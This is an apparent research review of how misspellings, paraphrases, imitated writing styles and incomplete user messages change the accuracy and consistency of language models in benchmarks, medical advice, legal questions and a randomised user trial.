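| What the researchers repaired | Llama 3.1 8b | Mistral 7b | Gemma 2 9b | Qwen3.5 9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
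| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Content only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

For Llama, the errors had lowered accuracy by 34 points. Repairing both restored about 24 of them, while repairing only the attention lowered accuracy by another 14. The percentages for Qwen are extreme because the errors had lowered its accuracy by only 14 points, so even small changes are a large share of that loss.

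The attention-only row is the most informative. Returning attention to its normal pattern clearly hurt performance in three of the four models, but it should have helped if misspelt words were merely a distraction. The models probably use the pieces of a misspelt word to work out what it was. The gains from repairing both are less surprising, since that repair nearly gives the model the clean prompt.

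### Evidence that doesn't fit the token explanation

Misspelling words usually increases a prompt's token count, so Zhu and colleagues controlled for length. They tested Llama 3.1 8b on 500 GSM8K problems, again misspelling a tenth of the words in some prompts. They padded other prompts with neutral words until they had as many tokens as the misspelt ones.

| Version of the prompt | Average tokens | Accuracy |
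|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2% |
| Neighbouring keys | 62 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 68.2% |

Zhu and colleagues compare padding with neighbouring-key errors and conclude that broken words matter more than length. But the gap is only two points, and with 500 problems its standard error is about three points if the scores are treated as independent. Swapped letters broke up the text as much as neighbouring-key errors did, but the model did better with them than with the harmless padding. The researchers acknowledge that this result doesn't fit the pattern.

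The control also failed to reproduce the effect it was meant to explain. In the main experiment, neighbouring-key errors lowered the model's GSM8K score by 18 points and swapped letters lowered it by 28. In the control, with the same model and error rate, the drops were 5 points and 1 point. Something else about the set-up must have differed, and the control is weak support for the theory until someone identifies that difference.

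As stronger support, the researchers offer a regression on 4,160 cases that a model had answered correctly before the errors were introduced. Cases with more broken-up text were more likely to go wrong, and the relation became stronger after controlling for length. But the data mix error rates from 5% to 30%, so prompts with more broken-up text generally have more misspelt words. The regression therefore can't easily separate the effect of broken-up tokens from other effects of misspelling, such as ambiguity.

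Scanning software's errors are also hard to reconcile with the theory that errors lower accuracy by breaking the text into more pieces. In a test of Llama 3.3 70b on 100 GSM8K problems, scanning errors in a fifth of the words broke up the text about three times as much as swapped letters in a tenth of the words. Yet accuracy was 93% with the scanning errors and 79% with the swaps, compared with 95% on clean prompts. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce more familiar pieces. That is plausible, but it changes the theory to one about which pieces the text contains rather than how many, and that needs a separate test.

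Altered numbers may explain part of the damage more simply. If the software swaps the digits of 24, the problem contains 42, and a model that solves it correctly will be marked wrong. In the four smaller models, 77% of the correct answers on GSM8K became wrong when an error hit a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. No reader could recover the original number from the altered prompt, so these changes don't preserve meaning in the sense used here. The results for larger models fit this account. Swapped letters lowered the score of GPT-5.4 without reasoning by 15 points on GSM8K and only one on BoolQ, and they didn't lower Llama 3.3 70b's score on BoolQ.

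The 33% still needs an explanation, since those errors affected only words. Tokens may well explain it for small models. A second experiment also supports the broader idea that damage depends on which information the error destroys. It used mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, and swapped letters in either the relevant part or the irrelevant sentence. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the swaps were in the relevant part and by 2.5 when they were in the irrelevant sentence, although the misspelt words drew attention in both cases.

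### Why a spelling corrector may not help

Zhu and colleagues tested whether putting a spelling corrector in front of Llama 3.1 8B would protect users from their own typing errors. Under neighbouring-key errors, the corrector recovered 30% of the lost accuracy on BoolQ and 13% on GSM8K. Under swapped letters, it lowered accuracy on both benchmarks further, because it often chose a real word other than the intended one.

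Asking the model to repair the prompt first recovered half of the loss on GSM8K under neighbouring-key errors, but it lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Warning the model that the prompt might contain errors lowered accuracy in all four combinations of benchmark and error type.

These tests used a small model and 100 questions each, and commercial spelling correctors may be better than the one in the experiment. A better corrector would still miss errors in numbers, because 24 mistyped as 42 is still a valid number, whereas "meltde" is not a word.

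### Why studies disagree about the size of the effect

Differences in models, tasks and scoring affected the results of Brittlebench and of Zhu and colleagues more than the error rate did. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.28 points when Brittlebench misspelt about half the words, whereas GPT-5.4 lost at least 9.3 points to neighbouring-key errors when Zhu and colleagues misspelt only a tenth. Within each study, though, more errors did more harm.

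In *perturber*, Tran (2026) points to a more basic problem: two studies that report results for "typos" may have used quite different edits. The paper describes an IBM software library that precisely defines 68 changes so that researchers can apply the same ones.

Whether an edit is judged to keep the meaning depends on what the judge is asked. A model judge in Tran's evaluation found that only 74% of word-level edits kept the meaning, compared with 99.8% in Romanou and colleagues' Brittlebench. Tran's judge compared the meaning of two texts, while Romanou and colleagues asked whether the answer to a question had changed. Dropping a word can easily change a sentence's meaning without changing the answer. Tran's figure also comes from only six original texts, so it is more a trial of the method than an estimate.

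Errors do less harm in tasks where the rest of the prompt helps a model recover the meaning. A passage in BoolQ may give several clues to the answer, whereas a number in GSM8K usually appears once. Programming tasks are even more fragile. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, Brittlebench's word-level changes lowered the score of Llama 3.3 70b from 47.56% to 1.83%. The models often interpreted the task correctly but copied the errors into their code, as in `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which cannot run. HumanEval prompts contain the beginning of a program, so the changes damaged code as well as prose. The result is therefore weak evidence of how models handle a misspelled request for code in plain English.

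Scoring can affect results more than the errors themselves. Llama 3.3 70b solved 53.75% of the original GSM8K problems in Brittlebench and 92% in one of Zhu and colleagues' tests. Both figures are for clean prompts, so the gap must come from how the researchers posed the problems, drew the samples or extracted the answers. In Brittlebench, the same model's GSM8K score rose by nearly 12 points when the prompt included a persona or similar addition. A persona can't give a model arithmetic skills it lacks, so it may have led the model to present its answer in a form that the scoring software recognised.

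Answers in the wrong format may also explain some of Claude's drop in the main results, where typing errors, missing small words and runs of spaces lowered its score by an average of 5.11 points. In the experiment on step-by-step reasoning, Romanou and colleagues excluded questions for which they couldn't extract an answer. The same three changes then lowered Claude's score by 2.79 points when it answered without such reasoning. The experiment probably also gave more weight to the benchmarks with the most questions, which may explain some of the difference.

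*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the scoring method can affect the results. It added one polite, random or insulting word to the end of each of 900 questions and allowed each model only one token for its answer. A random word such as "banana" lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59% to 46%, and that of GPT-5-nano from 65% to 60%. Polite words had little effect, lowering GPT-5-nano's score by 1.4 points and raising Gemini's by 0.9. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and most were no longer statistically significant.

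A model limited to one token cannot correct a bad start. If the stray word "banana" makes it begin by commenting on that word, its answer is wrong, although in a normal conversation it could go on to give the right one. The results of Shimgekar and colleagues are therefore better evidence about one-token answers than about what a chat user would experience.

### When a null result hides changed answers

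Tran's preview of a larger study includes a real case like the four-question example, where answers changed but the average did not. One of its edits swaps commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there". On ARC-Challenge, this edit changed around fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost unchanged, because about as many wrong answers became right as right answers became wrong.

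We can't tell from Tran's figures how many users would get a different answer in a real conversation, because the preview scores models by comparing the probabilities of the listed options. Hua and colleagues found that this method can exaggerate sensitivity.

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between attending to a person or animal at little risk and rescuing an object that was about to be damaged. In one experiment, they edited the reasoning that three Qwen models had written before choosing. Removing the principle that living beings come before property made the models choose the person or animal less often, by about 10 to 15 points. Paraphrasing the principle without changing its meaning had no such effect.

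This comparison is well designed because it pairs a change that should matter with one that shouldn't. It indicates that the models responded to the content of the reasoning and were fairly insensitive to its wording. But the paraphrased text was the model's own, which was already fluent and explicit, so the finding doesn't apply to users who word the original request differently.

The evidence also lags behind model releases. Li and colleagues included GPT-5.6 Sol in their main benchmark, but their result on paraphrased reasoning concerns Qwen models. GPT-5.4 is the newest OpenAI model in the tests of typing errors, and Claude Opus 4.5 is the only Claude model in Brittlebench. It is not known whether later models handle misspelt prompts better, and the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 gives little reason to assume they do. Accuracy on clean prompts rose by about three points, while the drop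 from neighbouring-key errors stayed at eight or nine points without reasoning.

### Training a model to give stable answers

The obvious way to make a model less sensitive to phrasing is to train it on several wordings of each request. Sadrieh compared this with other training methods on four models from two families. It gave the best average accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance across wordings of the same question, so a user's chance of a right answer could still depend a good deal on phrasing. This agrees with what Seleznyov and colleagues found for light retraining.

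Sadrieh's explanation is that different wordings push the model's weights in different directions during training. For each wording, the training software calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Ordinary training averages these gradients. For 57% of the trainable weights, the gradients from at least two wordings pointed in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' total size.

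Suppose that three wordings call for changes of +0.4, +0.3 and −0.4 to one weight. The ordinary average is

(0.4 + 0.3 − 0.4) / 3 = 0.1

Sadrieh's alternative borrows a method for combining separately trained models. It first discards very small changes, then finds the direction that most of the wordings favour and averages only the changes in that direction:

(0.4 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.35

The weight now moves further in the direction shared by most wordings. A second version discards changes at random instead of by size and enlarges the rest to compensate. In models whose weights could all change, these methods nearly halved the variance across wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy.

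The small loss in accuracy suggests that ignoring a wording's gradient for a weight, when it conflicts with the others, didn't seriously hurt performance on that wording on average. This may be because the wordings are versions of the same request, so an adjustment that helps only one of them may reflect a quirk of its phrasing that the model is better off not learning.

Sadrieh also tested two methods that reward consistency directly, a form of consistency training and a method that brings the model's internal representations of different wordings closer together. Both worked less well than expected because their gains didn't carry over to new test data. This seriously limits their value for ease of use, since users will always think of wordings that developers didn't include in the training data.

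Zhou and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts an average shift from a model's internal values. It removes only the shift that many disturbances have in common, whereas Sadrieh's gradient methods reduce the variation between wordings of a question. If typing errors lowered a model's accuracy mainly by shifting its internal values in the same direction, the correction would be the remedy that needs less computation. If the model instead did better on some questions and worse on others, as in Tran's preview, subtracting one average would help little.

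Neither approach has been tested on models with more than 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh's wordings are complete, correctly spelt instructions, so we can't infer from the halved variance whether the same training would help with typing errors such as "expkains".

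## Tests that imitate how particular groups write

Random typing errors and machine-made paraphrases can show whether a change of wording makes a model's answers worse. To find out which groups get worse answers because of how they write, researchers imitate the writing of particular groups, such as anxious patients, teenagers or litigants without a lawyer. An average over all users can hide consistently worse answers for one of these groups.

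Let *g* be a group of users, and let *p(x | i, g)* be the share of that group who phrase request *i* as *x*. Weighting answer quality by these shares, instead of the shares for all users, gives the average quality for that group.

Suppose that 95% of users get a right answer 90% of the time and the other 5% get one 60% of the time. The overall average is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%

That is only 1.5 points below the majority's success rate, although people in the small group get a wrong answer four times as often.

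Such a loss is also harder to recover from than a typo, because someone whose usual way of writing confuses the model will probably word a second attempt much like the first.

A fair comparison requires the groups to make the same requests. If older people asked mostly about medicines and younger people mostly about films, a gap between the model's scores for the two groups could come from the subject rather than from how they write.

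### Benchmarks rewritten in the style of invented people

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, kept the requests fixed by rewriting existing benchmarks in the styles of 1,200 invented people, or personas. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose 100 short descriptions of people, covering such things as their job, hobbies or interests.
2. Make 12 versions of each by adding one detail about native language (Chinese, English or Spanish), gender or sexual identity, education, or age.
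3. Have a language model rewrite each benchmark prompt as that person would put it. The model has to keep all the information, add none, and decline if it can't do the job.
4. Have a model check that the rewritten text still contains what is needed for the right answer, and discard it if not.
5. Give the remaining prompts to ten open-weight models with 1 to 109 billion parameters.

The model that rewrote the prompts for each persona also rewrote them in standard American English. Each persona's prompts can therefore be compared with standard English prompts rewritten by the same model, a valuable control that E-Bench lacks.

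The table gives the results for the three benchmarks. The third column compares the best-scoring quarter of personas with the worst-scoring quarter.

| Benchmark | Spread of score changes across personas, by model | Average gap, best to worst quarter | Qwen3 32b, best to worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (short answers about a text) | 27% to 55% | 20 | 0.14 to 0.12 (similarity to the correct answer) |
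| CosmosQA (common-sense multiple choice) | 9% to 46% | 11 | 78% to 73% |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 43% to 80% | 28 | 18% to 12% |

Truong and colleagues report gaps of 20, 11 and 28 percentage points, but these are probably relative changes. Qwen3 32b scored 18% on DS-1000 with the best personas, so it could not have lost 28 points. It lost six points, or a third of its successes, which is still a serious loss for the users concerned. It lost five points on CosmosQA.

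The CoQA scores are hard to interpret. A similarity of 0.14 on a scale that goes up to 1 is very low for a task whose answers are in the text. The models may have replied in full sentences when the reference answer was a word or two. If so, a persona's style could lower the score by leading the model to write a longer reply, even a correct one.

### Which styles go with low scores

The best personas wrote at about a first-year college reading level. Their prompts were more academic and technical, with more nouns and more complex sentences. The worst personas wrote at a middle-school level, with simpler sentences and more hedges such as "maybe".

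Fourteen personas were in the worst quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. If each model's worst quarter were drawn at random, about 2% of personas would be in it for six or more models on one benchmark, and almost none on all three. Nine of the fourteen had not finished high school, and four were elderly.

However, the correlation between models in how well they did with each persona varied widely. It was 0.84 on CoQA, 0.44 on DS-1000 and only 0.07 on CosmosQA, where a model was hardly more likely to do badly with a persona if another model had.

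A high correlation could mean that models trained on similar text share a difficulty with certain styles, or that some rewrites blurred the facts, which would make the questions harder for every model. The check in step 4 guards against missing facts, and Truong and colleagues report failures on prompts where the models could recognise that the necessary information was there. But a rewrite can include a fact and still make it harder to find. Having a few people answer the same questions from the best and worst rewrites would help distinguish between the two explanations.

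The researchers also simulated how a change in writing style could affect a public ranking for DS-1000, and found that a model could fall 19 places or rise 14. This exaggerates the effect, because the simulation changed one model's score and kept its competitors' scores fixed. In the experiment, where every model was tested with the same personas, the ranking shifted only slightly.

### Hedged, colourful and misspelt messages to a doctor

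The way a patient writes could affect the medical advice a model gives, and worse advice may do harm. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine changes to patients' messages that should not alter the medical facts. The messages came from 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each message three times.

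A small Llama model then labeled whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. The table shows the results for managing at home, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Changed to managing at home, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
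| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The figures are in percentage points, after subtracting the change that occurred when the researchers reran the original messages. They therefore exclude ordinary variation between runs, which Brittlebench's figures include. The last column uses only the cases for which clinicians had supplied an answer, about 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

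Typing errors changed the advice about as often as swapping the patient's gender, but did not clearly shift it towards less care. Colourful language changed the advice most and shifted it towards managing at home. A patient who writes "wow, it really hurts" may be told to stay at home, but would have been told to go to a clinic if they had described the same problem more plainly.

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change. If more patients wrongly stayed at home while the total number of errors stayed the same, fewer patients must have received care they didn't need. The measured drop in performance would have been about zero, even though the errors had become more dangerous.

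Gourabathina and colleagues found that, after most of the changes, the models altered their advice about seeing a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly told women not to go. When the message contained extra spaces, errors were about 7% more frequent for women. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men in several conditions, but the models still wrongly told more women than men to manage at home.

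Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped the patients by the gender the model guessed. This suggests that a model may react to cues in the style or subject of a message. It doesn't prove that the guess caused the different advice, because messages from patients the model guessed were female may also describe different complaints.

The researchers also tested 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology, including simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. The seven changes they used here lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points in every setting. Removing gender from a written case lowered it by 8.5 points, capital letters by 8.0 and typing errors by 7.0. Such similar drops are suspicious because these changes have little in common. A difference in how the researchers processed the original and changed cases could produce the same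 pattern.

### Whether people react to style too

E-Bench's creators assumed that a person would cope with different wordings. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They gave four language models and 36 medical students messages in various styles, including uncertain and colourful ones, and asked both groups the same three questions about care. There were 100 messages in each of these two styles, and three students read each message. No student saw two versions of the same case.

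The researchers conclude that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students. Summaries written by GPT-4 changed the students' decisions but not the models'.

The evidence on style is weaker than it looks because it relies on mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about the answer to one version of a message from the answer to the other. Mutual information is low when answers change a lot between versions, but also when they hardly vary from message to message. The models almost never recommended managing at home, while the students did so much more often, by about 37% on average.

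Suppose a model recommends managing at home in 2% of cases and always gives the same answer after a message is reworded. The mutual information between its answers before and after rewording is 0.14 bits. A student who recommends managing at home in 40% of cases, and changes 20% of answers after rewording, half in each direction, scores 0.26 bits. The student therefore appears steadier than the model, even though the model's answers never change. It would be easier to interpret the share of answers that change after rewording, compared with the share that change between repeated readings of the same message.

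One feature of the design does support the researchers' conclusion. Different students read the two versions, so ordinary disagreement between people lowered the students' mutual information. The students still had the higher mutual information, even though they disagreed often and their agreement beyond chance scored only 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect.

Human doctors may also be right to react to some of these changes. The instructions for uncertain language called for words such as "possibly" and "suppose". "I suppose I have chest pain" is weaker evidence of chest pain than "I have chest pain", so the change may not fully preserve the meaning. It is easier to argue that exclamations such as "wow" are irrelevant.

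### Health questions in everyday language

Everyday language barely lowered models' accuracy in CLINIC. Ghosh and colleagues rephrased factual multiple-choice questions as a lay person might ask them and compared the accuracy of 13 models before and after. They report average accuracy separately for languages with many, some and few digital resources, which gives 39 comparisons. Accuracy fell by one point in 18 of them, didn't change in 20, and rose by two points in one.

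The language of the question affected accuracy far more than its formality did. GPT-4o-mini answered 76% of the original questions correctly in the group that includes English and Spanish, and 59% in the group of Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 80% and 45%. Llama 3.2 3b, a far smaller model, scored 53% in the second group, so some of Gemini's drop may come from the scoring, which looked for the chosen option by matching text.

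The results of CLINIC and the study of patients' messages can both be right, because they test different kinds of question. A factual multiple-choice question has one correct answer, and the options help the model identify what the question is about. Deciding whether a patient should stay at home takes judgment, and a small change in the message can change the answer in a borderline case. Ghosh and colleagues also don't report how many individual answers changed.

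The exam format is a general weakness of medical benchmarks. Abinitha Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on exam questions, but that people then use the models for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

Alkaeed also varied the wording of health questions, using software to replace medical terms with clinical synonyms, so that "fever" became "pyrexia" and "shortness of breath" became "dyspnea". The software also replaced "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope", which is the instrument and not a synonym. On 100 exam questions, the share of valid responses from GPT-3.5 fell from 99% to 96% with the new terms and to 94% with restructured sentences. The paper's conclusion presents such figures as accuracy, but a valid response can be wrong. Patients are more likely to replace "dyspnea" with "can't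 catch my breath" than the reverse, so the result is little evidence of how well the model handles their wording.

### Legal questions without a lawyer

About three quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer, according to research cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026). Legal benchmarks don't represent these people well, because a lawyer has already picked out the relevant facts for the test questions and put them in order. Lou and Shin regard scores on these benchmarks as an upper bound on the performance a person without a lawyer could expect from a model.

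They illustrate the argument with 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law exams, and three small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. They changed the questions in three ways:

- They put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word.
- They placed 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and as many after it, and removed all line breaks.
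- They inserted two such sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer options.

Accuracy generally fell under all three changes, and the models' ranking changed. Lou and Shin give the scores only in charts and describe the experiment as a primer, not as definitive evidence. With 100 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is five points, so a change in the ranking of three similar models could easily be due to chance. Adding more errors did not always lower accuracy further, which may also be due to chance.

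The printed example also has more errors than most people who want help with an eviction would make. It is supposed to have one error in every four words, but its first sentence, which begins "Based o the followung context, lease select ll statements", has six in 13.

The larger problem is that lay people wouldn't ask these questions. A tenant doesn't give a model four statements about contract law to choose from. Lou and Shin review research on how people without lawyers write, including a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. Judges and clerks in the survey complained of missing facts and of important facts buried in a confusing narrative. The scenery imitates the second problem only mildly, because a model can easily separate a description of a sunset from the facts about a contract. Irrelevant details of the dispute itself would be harder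 to ignore. The experiment doesn't imitate missing facts, which may be the most common difficulty and the one that a model can't solve without asking.

Lou and Shin also warn that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers. They cite a study in which training for better reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer questions that lacked necessary information. Lawyers supply that information and so benefit from better reasoning, while lay people get confident answers to incomplete questions. The mechanism is plausible, but their experiment can't test it because it doesn't compare older and newer models. The gap could also widen even if everyone got better advice, as long as the advice to people without lawyers improved more slowly.

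### Dialects and second languages

Spelling mistakes are a poor way to imitate second-language writing. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues used typing errors and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English, among other groups. But people who learned English later in life may spell well and still leave out articles, choose unexpected prepositions or translate idioms word for word, so the test doesn't show what advice such patients would get. The translated prompts in PromptRobust are somewhat closer to second-language writing because their phrasing comes from another language.

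Truong and colleagues gave some of their personas Chinese or Spanish as a native language, and on CoQA and CosmosQA native language was among the persona details most strongly related to performance. But the rewriting model was instructed to use grammatically correct American English, so the grammar of second-language English doesn't explain this relationship.

Dialect raises a further difficulty because dialects differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. In African American English, "he be coughing" means that he coughs regularly, while "he coughing" means that he is coughing now. A model that reads both as "he is coughing" loses a distinction that a doctor needs to tell a chronic complaint from a new one. Software that "corrects" the sentence before it reaches the model causes the same problem. A model asked to imitate the dialect could make the opposite mistake and insert "be" in sentences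 that don't describe anything habitual.

Only someone who knows the dialect can reliably catch such errors. CLINIC used a similar check for languages rather than dialects. Its 22 native speakers each checked 50 questions, though they didn't cover all 15 languages. The persona rewrites had no comparable check by the people whose writing they imitated. Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models associated African American English with stereotypes about its speakers. These associations give reason to expect unequal answers, but they don't measure how much worse the answers are.

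### How far to trust an imitation

An imitation that exaggerates the features a model associates with a group probably makes the measured performance gap too large. The gap will probably be too small if the imitation is tidier than the group's real messages, without their mistakes and omissions.

Truong and colleagues' test may have both problems. Its rewrites are tidy, with perfect grammar even when the supposed writer left school early. They also hedge more for such writers, which may be a stereotype from the model's training data. The researchers warn that their personas don't represent how real groups write, and that the test concerns the assumptions about language that models have learned. It is therefore good evidence that models do worse with simple, hedged prose, but not that they do worse for people with little schooling.

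The colourful messages in the medical studies are closer to caricature, because the instructions listed the exclamations to use. Truong and colleagues report that, in earlier research, models matched a group's writing better when told only which group to imitate than when given a description of its style. Neither method shows how often people in the group write that way, which is needed to estimate *p(x | i, g)*.

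Some combinations of writer and request are also improbable. Someone who never finished high school may well ask about a film or a sore knee, but would seldom ask how to reshape a table of data in Python. The largest relative losses in the persona test were on this kind of coding task. These losses would affect few people if most people who ask for such code write in the technical style that did best.

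None of these tests compares a model's answers to imitated prompts with its answers to prompts that members of the same group wrote. The Reddit posts in the medical studies are human writing, but they served as the originals, and a model produced the hedged and colourful versions. To compare the two directly, researchers would need the same request in three forms: as people outside the group write it, as people in the group write it, and as a model imitates the group. Then

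real gap = score for outsiders' prompts − score for the group's own prompts

imitated gap = score for outsiders' prompts − score for imitated prompts

If the two gaps were similar in size across many requests, imitations could replace some of the more expensive human writing in later tests. The comparison would also need many writers, because people of the same age or education differ widely in how they write.

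Such material may already exist for legal claims. Lou and Shin describe a 2022 experiment in which lay people and trained lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock online court portal. Retired judges, who weren't told who wrote each claim, rated the lay claims lower overall, although some lay people did very well and some lawyers did badly. A researcher could give both sets of claims to a language model, then add model-written imitations of the lay claims and see whether the imitations produce a similar gap.

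## Studies of people using the models

Tests with rewritten or imitated prompts leave out the person who has to decide what to type and how to interpret the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., Nature Medicine, February 2026) reports a preregistered, randomised trial that put 1,298 adults in the UK in that position. Participants had to deal with a medical problem as though it had happened to them at home.

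### A trial of medical advice

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed conditions that could explain each case, and the researchers combined their lists. The scenarios gave more detail about the patient's daily life and medical history than the problem required, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

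The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each person handled up to two scenarios, and the trial collected 600 responses per group. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming at least one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct.

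The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | under about 48% | no significant difference from participants using a model |

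The 48% follows from Bean and colleagues' finding that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used a model. If 34.5% of the participants with a model had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.345 / 0.655 = 0.53. Multiplying by 1.76 gives odds of 0.93 for the control group, or a share of 48%. Participants with a model did significantly worse than the control group on conditions, although the paper's abstract describes them as "no better than the control group" on both questions.

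For the course of action, 43% of all responses were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing. The models themselves were less accurate on this question, so there was less correct advice for users to follow. Even when given the whole scenario, Llama 3 chose correctly less than half the time, and its lead over the people who used it was not statistically significant.

People who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more willing to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. Davis's questionnaire measures what users believe about a system, so it could easily have failed to show that GPT-4o hadn't improved their results.

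### Where the right answer got lost

A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of the conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% of those with Llama 3 and 73.2% of those with Command R+. The average is about 69%, which is 26 percentage points below the models' average when they received the full scenario. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

How people wrote their messages can explain only the 26-point loss, and probably not all of it. The researchers' prompt asked the models to name conditions, but a participant might have asked only whether to see a doctor, which a model could answer well without naming a condition.

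The larger loss occurred after a model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34% correct, so participants were barely able to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Users could still have this difficulty with a model whose answers never varied with wording.

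To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. With 30 transcripts, the standard error of the share of incomplete first messages is about nine percentage points, so the share can't be estimated more precisely than "roughly half".

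The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Some users noticed errors and corrected the model, including one whose model had misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone.

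### Different words or missing facts

Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, the right advice for bleeding around the brain. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, the two described the same symptoms, but one wrote "worst headache ever" and the other called the headache "terrible". If so, the difference in advice would be a striking example of sensitivity to wording.

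However, Bean and colleagues note under the transcripts that only one participant said the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a warning sign for this kind of bleeding, so the two messages differed in an important fact. A summary of the trial by Bean and colleagues gives "suddenly" as one of two examples of words that dramatically changed the models' answers. A doctor might also react differently to the two messages, but would probably ask the patient who hadn't mentioned a sudden onset how the headache began. GPT-4o's failure to ask is a serious fault, but a benchmark that changes the wording of prompts while preserving their meaning would not detect it.

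The trial mixes these two causes throughout. To separate them, a researcher could take a participant's message and add the missing facts in the same style, without tidying the rest. If *q* is the quality of the model's answer, then

loss from wording = *q*(full scenario) − *q*(completed message)

loss from missing facts = *q*(completed message) − *q*(original message)

Benchmarks that reword prompts, such as E-Bench, are meant to measure only the loss caused by wording. Bean and colleagues have published the conversations from their study, so someone could make this comparison without recruiting new participants. They haven't reported one, and their transcripts suggest that missing facts caused much of the loss.

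A model that lacks a fact may do best to ask for it, as with the question about cooking rice. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models advise patients on the care they need, gives an example of an incomplete complaint. The case becomes an emergency if the user goes on to report weakness on one side of the body, but brief advice on self-care might be enough if the user had only skipped a meal and recovered quickly. An answer that covers both possibilities mixes reassurance with warnings, and the user may not be able to interpret it.

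*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticizes medical benchmarks for using cases that somebody has already put into a usable form. Lou and Shin make much the same criticism of legal benchmarks.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of rewording from the effect of receiving information gradually. The researchers took 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks, covering code, database queries, software commands, school mathematics, captions for tables and summaries of documents. A language model split each request into short pieces, which the researchers then checked and edited.

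In one of the mathematics problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first piece contains only the question of how long it will take before he is ready for the snowball fight. Later pieces supply the rate, the target and finally the melting. A model that answers before it receives the piece about melting will give three hours, but the right answer is five.

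The researchers compared three ways of giving a model the same information: the original request, a single prompt listing all the pieces, and a conversation in which a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. They ran each of 15 models ten times on every request in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows how much of its original score a model kept, averaged over the tasks.

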